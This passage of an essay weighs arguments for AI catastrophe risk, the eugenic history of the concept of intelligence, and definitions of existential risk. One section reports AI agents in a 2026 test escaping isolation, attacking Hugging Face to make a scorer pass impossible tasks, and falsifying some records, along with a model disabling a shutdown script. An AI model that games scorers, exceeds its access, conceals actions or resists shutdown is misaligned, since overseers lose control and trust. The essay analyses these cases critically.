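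Defenders can also object that Thorstad sets the bar too high. He works from a six-premise version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, whereas Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. If developers run millions of copies of many systems, a few misaligned ones might be enough. That depends largely on whether the well-behaved systems and the people running them could stop the others, which is a question about the fourth premise.

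A successful attack on one premise lowers the estimate of the risk without taking it to zero. Carlsmith's 2021 report gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together, they give about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad challenges the third and fourth premises, which concern the difficulty of alignment and power-seeking. Halving both of those probabilities would reduce the 5% to about 1.3%. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish what they need to, and the danger could be real even if he is right.

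### What AI agents did in 2026

Much of Thorstad's evidence about trained systems comes from simple game-playing agents and polite conversation. The most important new evidence comes from a July 2026 incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

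OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

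This supports the second premise quite strongly. OpenAI wanted solutions, but the agents pursued a passing score, which is a smaller-scale version of the problem in Wiener's war game. Their behaviour also weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from conversation, because some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

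The third premise gets more limited support. Access and allies were useful even for a task as narrow as passing a test. But some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, which doesn't look like a drive for self-preservation. In a 2025 experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish some maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour went away when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The model seems to have been trying to complete its task, with no separate wish to survive, but it still resisted shutdown.

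On the fourth premise, the incident shows that agents can get past a leading company's controls and into another company's systems, but not that they could keep control of anything. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended, and investigators could later read what the agents had written. METR found no plan to harm people or hold on to power. There is still a very large gap between attacking a company to pass a test and permanently disempowering humanity, and counting such attacks won't measure that gap.

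Other findings from 2026 are similarly mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and tried to conceal something, but reports that none took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. The July agents came closer, with some successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all of it was on a small scale.

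There are reasons to read these reports with caution. The July investigators were two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and one of them had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms of access extremely restrictive. Investigators from the safety movement might exaggerate the incident, while OpenAI, which published its own report, had a commercial interest in playing it down.

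According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants deeper investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The answers would be much better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than the number of agents involved.

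### Surveys, and how many opinions they contain

No experiment can measure the probability of extinction from AI, so people turn to surveys. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 15% responded, 2,778 people in all. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on the exact question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

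Most of these people work on machine learning rather than AI safety, so the result counts against the view that only transhumanists worry. But it is weak evidence for any particular percentage. If everyone who ignored the survey would have answered below 10%, the lower of those two shares would fall from 38% to about 6%, and if they would all have answered 10% or more, it would rise to about 91%. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but the responses alone aren't enough to determine it.

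The answers also depended on the wording. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the full automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116. People with well-considered probabilities wouldn't give answers so far apart. The questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive. Knowing how to train a neural network also doesn't make somebody an expert on whether governments could contain a rogue one. The answers are nearly three years old and predate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

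The critics' best point applies here, because even partly shared testimony adds less than it seems to. Suppose that *n* people's estimates are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they make the same errors. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

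With a correlation of 0.2 between respondents' opinions, 100 people count as about 4.8 independent opinions, and 2,778 people count as about 5. Surveying more people would never have raised AI Impacts' figure above 5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who read the same papers and watched the same systems improve.

The risk of shared errors is probably higher within AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, and co-authors can still disagree about extinction, but such close collaboration makes shared errors more likely.

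This discount applies whether or not the common ancestor was a eugenicist. It doesn't imply that the danger is exaggerated, since a group with a shared outlook can underestimate a danger just as easily. The discount matters most for the fourth premise, where there is little to go on except judgement. For the second premise, a reader can ignore how many people agree and look at what the agents did.

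## General intelligence: a concept with a documented eugenic history

The argument that advanced AI could escape human control has no premise about heredity, but people usually state it in terms of "intelligence", and eugenicists did much of the early work on measuring intelligence. The influence is documented, because AI researchers who define general intelligence often cite the psychologists they borrowed from.

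### One factor from many tests

Galton named eugenics in *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), a book largely about measuring people's senses and minds. Anyone who wants abler people to have more children needs a way to identify them. Galton tried tests of reaction time, hearing and coordination, and he also invented the statistical idea of correlation. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman used correlation to argue that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others because they have more of a single "general intelligence", or *g*. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman himself suggested that measuring everyone's intelligence might make it feasible to select the better endowed for citizenship, and even for the right to have children.

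Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in France in 1905 to find pupils who needed extra help. American eugenicists used it to support forced sterilisation. When the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck in 1927, the evidence against her included a mental age of nine on an American version of Binet's test.

The arithmetic behind *g* is fairly simple. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and finds these correlations between their scores:

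| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Digit memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If a single hidden factor explains all these correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their "loadings". A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles are *v*, *a* and *p*, then *va* = 0.72, *vp* = 0.63 and *ap* = 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *v*² = 0.81, so *v* is 0.9, *a* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.7. Digit memory needs a loading of 0.6 to correlate at 0.54 with vocabulary. The psychologist can check the idea, because these loadings imply that digit memory should correlate at 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with puzzles, and it does. To estimate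 someone's *g*, she adds up their scores, giving more weight to the tests with higher loadings.

This doesn't show that people have one general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many separate abilities could produce the same pattern. For example, the mind could have 100 small, unrelated abilities, with the vocabulary test drawing on a random 81 of them, arithmetic on 64, puzzles on 49 and digit memory on 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic would then share about 52 abilities, which gives a correlation of 52/√(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other pairs would also match the table on average. Since minds with and without a general ability can produce the same correlations, no calculation on the table can distinguish them.

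In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. The regularity is well established. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and it predicts how they do at school and at work. Many psychologists reject the theory that a single capacity causes this regularity.

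Correlations between tests also can't show that one person was born with more *g* than another. Anything that affects all of a child's scores, such as malnutrition or bad schooling, helps produce a general factor. The Scientific American opinion article *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* reports that the eugenicist Carl Brigham took Jewish soldiers' poor scores in the First World War as evidence against the belief that Jews were highly intelligent. By the Second World War, Jewish people scored above average, a change too fast to be genetic.

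### The definition in "Sparks"

In 2023 Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson had published in The Wall Street Journal in December 1994. The definition, which does not refer to race, describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

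Gottfredson wrote "Mainstream Science on Intelligence" in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, and listed 25 conclusions that she called mainstream. According to these, intelligence tests are not culturally biased, white people's scores centre on an IQ of about 100 and black Americans' on about 85, and there is no persuasive evidence that the gap is closing. The signatories were more guarded about the cause of the gap, saying that nobody had a definitive answer but that genes might be part of it.

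Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. By her account, only seven of those who refused did so because they thought it misrepresented the mainstream. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, refused to sign. He counted only ten experts on measurement among the signatories, and objected that the statement did not allow for unequal education. The signatories included Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who had called the freedom to breed intolerable. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, reported that at least 20 signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, an organisation it regards as white supremacist.

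Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender said on their podcast in December 2025 that the paper had cited Gottfredson's statement until Bender publicly pointed out what else the statement contained. The Microsoft researchers chose their source carelessly. But they could drop the citation without retesting GPT-4, because none of their results relied on what Gottfredson had written about race.

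### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had quoted the same statement more than fifteen years earlier, and inferred from its 52 signatures that it was "fairly mainstream". Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. The two men collected definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this into a formula:

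Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment.

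The emphasis on generality in Legg and Hutter's formula, and part of the justification for its weights, come from psychometrics. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward people for preferring simple explanations. For example, a person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although a more complicated rule fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a basis for measuring intelligence.

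But Legg and Hutter also left out much of psychometrics. Unlike an IQ, their score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. It has no hereditary component, and it doesn't require abilities to be correlated. Spearman would have found no *g* if his tests had been uncorrelated, but their weighted sum always yields a number. If one agent is better at half of all tasks and another at the other half, the formula will normally still rank them, and the ranking will depend on the weights. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

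### Ranking minds and ranking people

Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' values survived in the movement to build AGI. Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University, ties this to intelligence in the 2025 book *Disabling Intelligences*. A review of the same title by Quinn (2026) quotes Williams's claim that eugenics separated worthy from unworthy life and that AI "is producing a separation between worthy and unworthy minds".

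Hanna and Bender go further, and say that ranking minds by a number is a eugenic project even if it cites no eugenicist. They are criticizing "A Definition of AGI" (2025), whose authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Yoshua Bengio. The paper tests AI systems on ten abilities taken from a theory of human cognition named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Cattell promoted a eugenic religion he had invented, and Carroll signed Gottfredson's statement. So prominent people in AI safety do use a measure with eugenic ancestry.

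The critics are right that "intelligence" is seldom a neutral word. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) and *Making Intelligence* (2022) both call it a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. Someone who calls a person unintelligent is rarely just reporting a test score. But a ranking of abilities implies a ranking of worth only if we also assume that abler people matter more. Chess ratings, for example, put every player on one scale but give no reason to think that weaker players matter less or should have fewer children.

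The argument for AI risk depends on rejecting the premise that ability entitles a mind to power. According to the argument, a machine could outperform people at nearly everything and still pursue goals that nobody should want. Someone who accepted the premise would have a reason to welcome such a machine.

Williams is more persuasive about systems that judge people. The book's examples include lending algorithms that discriminate against black mortgage applicants and medical and insurance companies whose AI harms disabled people. A company that uses a machine's output to decide what somebody gets can do this harm without holding any theory of general intelligence.

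### Replacing the word

We can test whether a claim about AI risk needs the concept of general intelligence by trying to state the claim without it. A typical claim is that an AI much more intelligent than people could escape our control. Restated in terms of capabilities, the claim might be that an AI could keep running after its developers try to shut it down if it can do weeks of software work without help, break into well-defended networks and copy itself to computers they don't control.

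The new version mentions no general factor, and people can test much of it, for example by giving a system programming jobs that take skilled people a known amount of time, or by seeing whether it can break into a practice network. Sceptics can also dispute a specific claim, for instance by arguing that defenders would have equally good tools. Gebru and Torres themselves urge researchers to work on "defined tasks" instead of AGI, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also calls for specific goals. This advice is about what to build, but it is just as useful for describing dangers.

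Replacing "much more intelligent" with a list of capabilities leaves out abilities that nobody has thought to list, and people who fear advanced AI often expect it to find a way out that its developers never considered. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the breadth of the original term, since he made skill at designing machines part of his definition. In terms of capabilities, an AI that does AI research better than people could speed up that research, but separate evidence would be needed to show whether the resulting systems would also be better at persuading voters or planning a war.

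Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both placed a "village idiot" close to Einstein on a scale of intelligence, with superintelligent machines far beyond them. They wanted to show that people differ very little compared with the machines that might exist, so AI could pass quickly from the bottom of the human range to the top. But "idiot" was once a technical term in mental testing, for adults with a mental age of two or less, and this use of "intelligence" should be dropped. We can say instead that once an AI can do a mediocre programmer's work, it may soon be able to do the best programmer's. This keeps the forecast and gives people a way to check it, without ranking people by intelligence.

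### One number for many benchmarks

If good performance at some tasks reliably came with good performance at others, people could recover some of what the substitution lost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes such a link in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model will solve more problems the further its score is above the difficulty. This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method comes from psychometrics, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams.

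Krakauer looked directly for a general factor in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation. When five tests all correlate equally at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + 4*r*)/5. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60%, the top of the usual human range, and 90% requires a correlation of about 0.88. An earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, found a share of 66%.

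A higher percentage doesn't mean AI models have more general intelligence than people. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer warns that newer AI models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything, which would produce a large general factor even if the skills had nothing else in common. Most models also learn from overlapping internet text, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

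Comparing only models of a similar age removes part of this problem. Using a four-benchmark version of the test, Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Newer models may be more specialised, but he acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

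Given these correlations, a model that scores high on some benchmarks will probably do well on similar ones. An index is therefore useful as a warning, because if a new model scores far above its predecessors, its developers have reason to test it for dangerous abilities before they release it. But they can't infer from the index how well the model would do at something unlike any benchmark, such as hiding from its operators for months, or whether it would try. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly at hacking, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks should base its threshold on performance on cyber tasks.

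"Intelligence" is therefore still useful as shorthand for abilities the speaker could list, and as the name of a summary score that helps predict untested ones, but not as the name of a quantity that guarantees every other ability once there is enough of it. "AGI" has a similar problem when people use it as a threshold for danger. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that claims about the risks of AGI are hard to interpret while experts disagree about what it is. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that existing systems already qualify by reasonable standards. A warning about AGI that doesn't specify what the system could do might refer to a machine that nobody has built or to one that millions of people already use.

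## Whose lives count in the definition of existential risk

People can warn about AI without using the word "intelligence", by listing what a system could do, but they can't say how bad a catastrophe would be without deciding whose lives matter and how much. Eugenicists regularly made such decisions. Tracing beliefs to a suspect origin also casts more doubt on values than on testable claims, so eugenic ancestry could weaken this part of the case for AI safety more than any other. The term "existential risk" already involves a decision about whose lives matter, because it treats some disasters as different in kind from all others.

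### Bostrom's definition and the posthuman future

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A terminal outcome kills people or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of living as they want to. A life sentence can be terminal for a prisoner, and genocide, which Bostrom notes "happened to several Indian nations", is terminal for a people. He defines existential risks, which are both global and terminal, as those whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

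Bostrom's idea of that potential comes from transhumanism. He names four kinds of existential disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, for example because a badly programmed superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. He defines the other three in terms of posthumanity, a society of beings who live much longer than we do and have much greater mental and physical capacities. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman, but only in a narrow and undesirable form. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable.

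If people lived in peace and good health for the next million years but never found a way to enhance themselves, Bostrom's scheme would count this as an existential disaster, a crunch he calls "technological arrest". Somebody who has no wish to become posthuman, or to have posthuman descendants, has little reason to agree. But they can deny that a crunch is a disaster and still fear a bang, such as an AI killing everyone.

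The list of crunches includes the entry on "dysgenic" pressures that Torres cites (the quotation marks are Bostrom's). Bostrom reasons that advanced civilisation may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, who in some places seem to have fewer children. If this went on long enough, humanity might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". He gives three reasons not to take this very seriously. IQ scores had risen steeply over the previous century, though it was unclear whether people's important abilities had improved as much. Parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. And human evolution is so slow that other developments would probably make the issue "moot" first.

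He also thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he still included dysgenic pressures. By contrast, he left supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to finish humanity. He says he tried to order his entries by probability, and he put dysgenic pressures above technological arrest. This is good evidence of continuity, since an old eugenic worry survives, in a weak form, in a founding paper of the field. But no other entry depends on it, and it has no bearing on whether an AI might kill people.

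An appendix to the paper comes closer to a eugenic programme. Bostrom imagines a future population of machine intelligences and human minds copied onto computers, which can all reproduce almost instantly. Competition might favour those that spent nothing on unproductive activities, such as play, until everything people value had disappeared. The only remedy might be "directed evolution", for instance by taxing minds that have no hobbies, and this would need a single authority at the top. Bostrom (2004) calls the remedy "a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution" in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Galton also wanted to control human evolution, but he wanted to favour the able and productive, while Bostrom wants to protect the unproductive from being outcompeted. A critic could fairly answer, with India's sterilisation campaign as evidence, that the power to decide who reproduces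 is dangerous whoever it is meant to protect.

### What later definitions dropped

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the wording. It defined an existential risk as one that could prematurely end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential for "desirable future development". Posthumanity was replaced by "technological maturity", defined as close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Crunches became "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. The dysgenic entry disappeared, though an endnote still mentions an irreversibly degenerating gene pool as one reason why a collapsed civilisation might never recover. Bostrom was still a transhumanist, and wrote that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might itself be an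 existential catastrophe.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This destruction could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or what Ord calls an "unrecoverable dystopia". The definition doesn't mention posthumans or technological maturity.

*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that Ord's version escapes them. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before it took up radical enhancement or settled much of space. If people then chose to stay human and remain on Earth, they would be using their potential in one way, not necessarily destroying it. Transhumanism remains in Ord's book, where he also suggests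 that keeping humanity for ever as it is now might waste most of its potential. But a reader can disagree with him about that and still accept his definition.

| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genocide destroys one people | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential |
| War kills 99% of people and the survivors rebuild | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential |
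| People live well but never get far beyond today's technology | Existential | Existential | Depends on what their potential was |
| A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow | Existential | Existential | Existential |

All three definitions therefore still require a loss to humanity as a whole, and "humanity" includes more than human beings. In 2013 Bostrom used the word to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

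Under a literal reading of Bostrom's 2013 definition, if an AI killed everybody and then built a splendid civilisation of conscious machines, this might not count as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth would have survived and might be making excellent use of its potential. Bostrom would surely call the killing of eight billion people an atrocity, and in 2002 he listed the annihilation of humankind by a superintelligence among the existential risks he called "bangs". But most people who fear being killed by AI would not fear it any less if the AI had a bright future, so the technical term doesn't quite match what they are afraid of.

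### The argument from future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

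Bostrom turns this into arithmetic. He assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when someone lives it or on whether the person exists yet. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each of them lives for a century, there could be this many future lives:

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) / 100 years = 10¹⁶

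Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million expected lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

He also considers a future in which most minds run on computers spread across the reachable universe, which could hold 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and calculates that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But his own figures give 10³⁰. An error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason not to base decisions on such numbers. Bostrom himself mentions unresolved problems about extremely small chances.

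Galton would not have accepted the assumptions, since he didn't think lives were equally valuable. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, another Forum post, defends longtermism as an extension of equality, on which people matter equally whatever their race, sex or date of birth. But someone can believe in equality and still reject the argument. They might think we owe a great deal to people who will exist, but that never existing is no loss to anyone. In that case the 10¹⁶ lives don't count against extinction, because those people would never have existed.

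### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

The passage critics quote most against longtermism comes from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead's main claim is that our actions matter most for how they affect the next millions or billions of years. Applying this to saving lives, he reasons that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving someone there may have larger effects on the future. He notes that saving a life in a poor country is about as important as saving one in a rich country by ordinary humanitarian standards, but it now seems more plausible to him that saving the life in the rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal.

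According to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Torres wrote in the magazine Current Affairs that these lines could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. The post replies that Beckstead regards all lives as having the same intrinsic value and is talking only about knock-on effects. The person in the rich country might be better placed to prevent a future catastrophe or invent something that helps later generations. The post adds that other things are not equal, because donations go much further in poor countries. Beckstead acted on this while writing the thesis, when he earned about $20,000 a year, gave thousands of dollars to charities working on global poverty, and served on the board of Giving What We Can, which encourages such donations.

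Saving a life costs much more in rich countries than in poor ones. Ord reports that £6 million in donations for malaria nets saved more than 2,000 lives, for less than £3,000 each. If it cost £300,000 to save a life in Britain, the knock-on effects would have to be 100 times as great as those of saving someone with nets before Beckstead's reasoning favoured spending the money in Britain.

How well the reply works depends on what "white supremacy" means. A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, commenting on the other Forum post, complained that most people take the term to mean the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others. Torres generally uses it in an academic sense, for a system that preserves the advantages white people gained from colonialism. The reply defeats the charge in the ordinary sense, since Beckstead never expressed that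 belief and his donations are evidence against it. In the academic sense, the charge can hold even if nobody's beliefs are at fault, so pointing out that Beckstead thinks all lives are equal doesn't answer it. If doctors followed his reasoning and everything else were equal, they would save the Norwegian before the Malawian, partly because of how wealth came to be distributed.

An appeal to knock-on effects doesn't separate this reasoning from eugenics either, because eugenicists also justified themselves by the effects on later generations. In the early 1960s a Seattle clinic had too few dialysis machines, so a committee of local citizens chose which patients would live, based partly on their income, education, occupation and likely future contribution. Even if its members believed that all the patients had equal intrinsic worth, a patient they turned away would still have died for being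 less useful. People accept some priorities of this kind, such as vaccinating nurses first in an epidemic, but a nurse soon helps identifiable patients, whereas Beckstead's reasoning applies to whole populations and appeals to effects that nobody can trace.

But his reasoning isn't about heredity. It implies that if a nurse moved from Malawi to Norway, her life would become more important to save once she had settled into work there, though her genes would be the same. It also includes no recommendation about who should have children.

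Rich countries produce most of the innovation, but also most of the technologies that longtermists consider dangerous, including advanced AI. Bostrom wrote that even saving a billion lives could raise or lower existential risk. If nobody can tell which, nobody can say that saving a productive worker in California is better for the far future than saving a farmer in Malawi. The passage therefore fails by longtermism's own standards, unless someone can show that extra innovation makes humanity safer.

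### Harm to part of humanity

In 2023 the news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said extinction was not very distant and "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026) quote this in *Whose Safety* as an example of how AI safety discounts harm to Black people and other groups.

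Tegmark was right that nobody suffers discrimination after extinction, but it doesn't follow that discrimination matters less now. Doctors treat a patient's pain even though it will stop mattering to her when she dies. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, there is a 90% chance that people will go on living with whatever surveillance governments and companies have built. The possibility of extinction is a reason, perhaps a very strong one, to try to prevent it, but it can't settle how to divide money and effort between that and other problems.

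Silva and Oduro also object more generally that problems affecting only a subgroup never count as existential, which is true by definition. Bostrom classes genocide as a "local" risk and describes disasters such as the world wars, smallpox and AIDS as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also writes that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and serious. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, says he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". But a high bar is harmless in itself. Doctors can define a pandemic as a disease that spreads across the world and still care about local outbreaks.

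The definition causes problems when people use it to set priorities. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By that rule, a future that includes a genocide is as "OK" as one that doesn't, and the genocide counts only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom says the rule isn't absolute, because there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Anyone who treats it as absolute will have no reason to spend any money on preventing the genocide while there is still some existential risk to reduce.

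Bostrom's way of adding up lives has a related defect, because it treats them as interchangeable. Suppose a government wipes out a small ethnic group, and within a century other families have filled the land with just as many people, who live equally well. Over a billion years the total number of good lives would barely change, so the sum would show almost no loss. A persecuted group has reason to object to this as well as to Galton's ranking of lives, but this mistake doesn't come from eugenics, and anyone who adds up welfare can make it.

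Some other reasons for caring about the future don't have this defect. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Adams includes particular cultural traditions in that project, "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". On his view, extinction would be a permanent loss, and so would the destruction of a people, however many others took their place.

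Silva and Oduro offer a different explanation for why harm to Black people is overlooked, drawn from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argued in 2003 that Western thought "overrepresents" one kind of person, the white, middle-class man she calls Man, by treating him as if he stood for all human beings. Colonisers defined him partly by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom they classed as less than human. People who speak of protecting humanity may therefore be protecting his interests without knowing it. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety likewise determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They also test the idea by counting what safety researchers publish.

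Wynter's argument works poorly against the fear of extinction itself, because an AI that killed everyone would kill Black people too, and they have as much interest as anyone in preventing that. The argument works better against the word "potential". When Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity would fail if it never became posthuman, he took an ambition common on the Extropians' email list and made it everyone's measure of success. One of his examples of a crunch is a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and stops technological progress. Many people would dread its rule because it would be a tyranny. Others would want its way of life if they could choose it freely, but his 2002 definition doesn't treat their preference as an alternative idea of success.

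Some people in the field accept part of this criticism. The Cambridge co-director who objected to Torres's language also wrote that the study of existential risk began among people at elite British universities and in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought such a narrow community would probably miss important values and might show "founder-effect biases". This is a sensible use of history because it helps the field decide whom to consult. Silva and Oduro go too far when they infer from the field's eugenic roots that its neglect of anti-Blackness is not accidental. The table above shows that the definitions exclude genocide, and a reader can see this without knowing who influenced Bostrom.

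### Counting only people alive now

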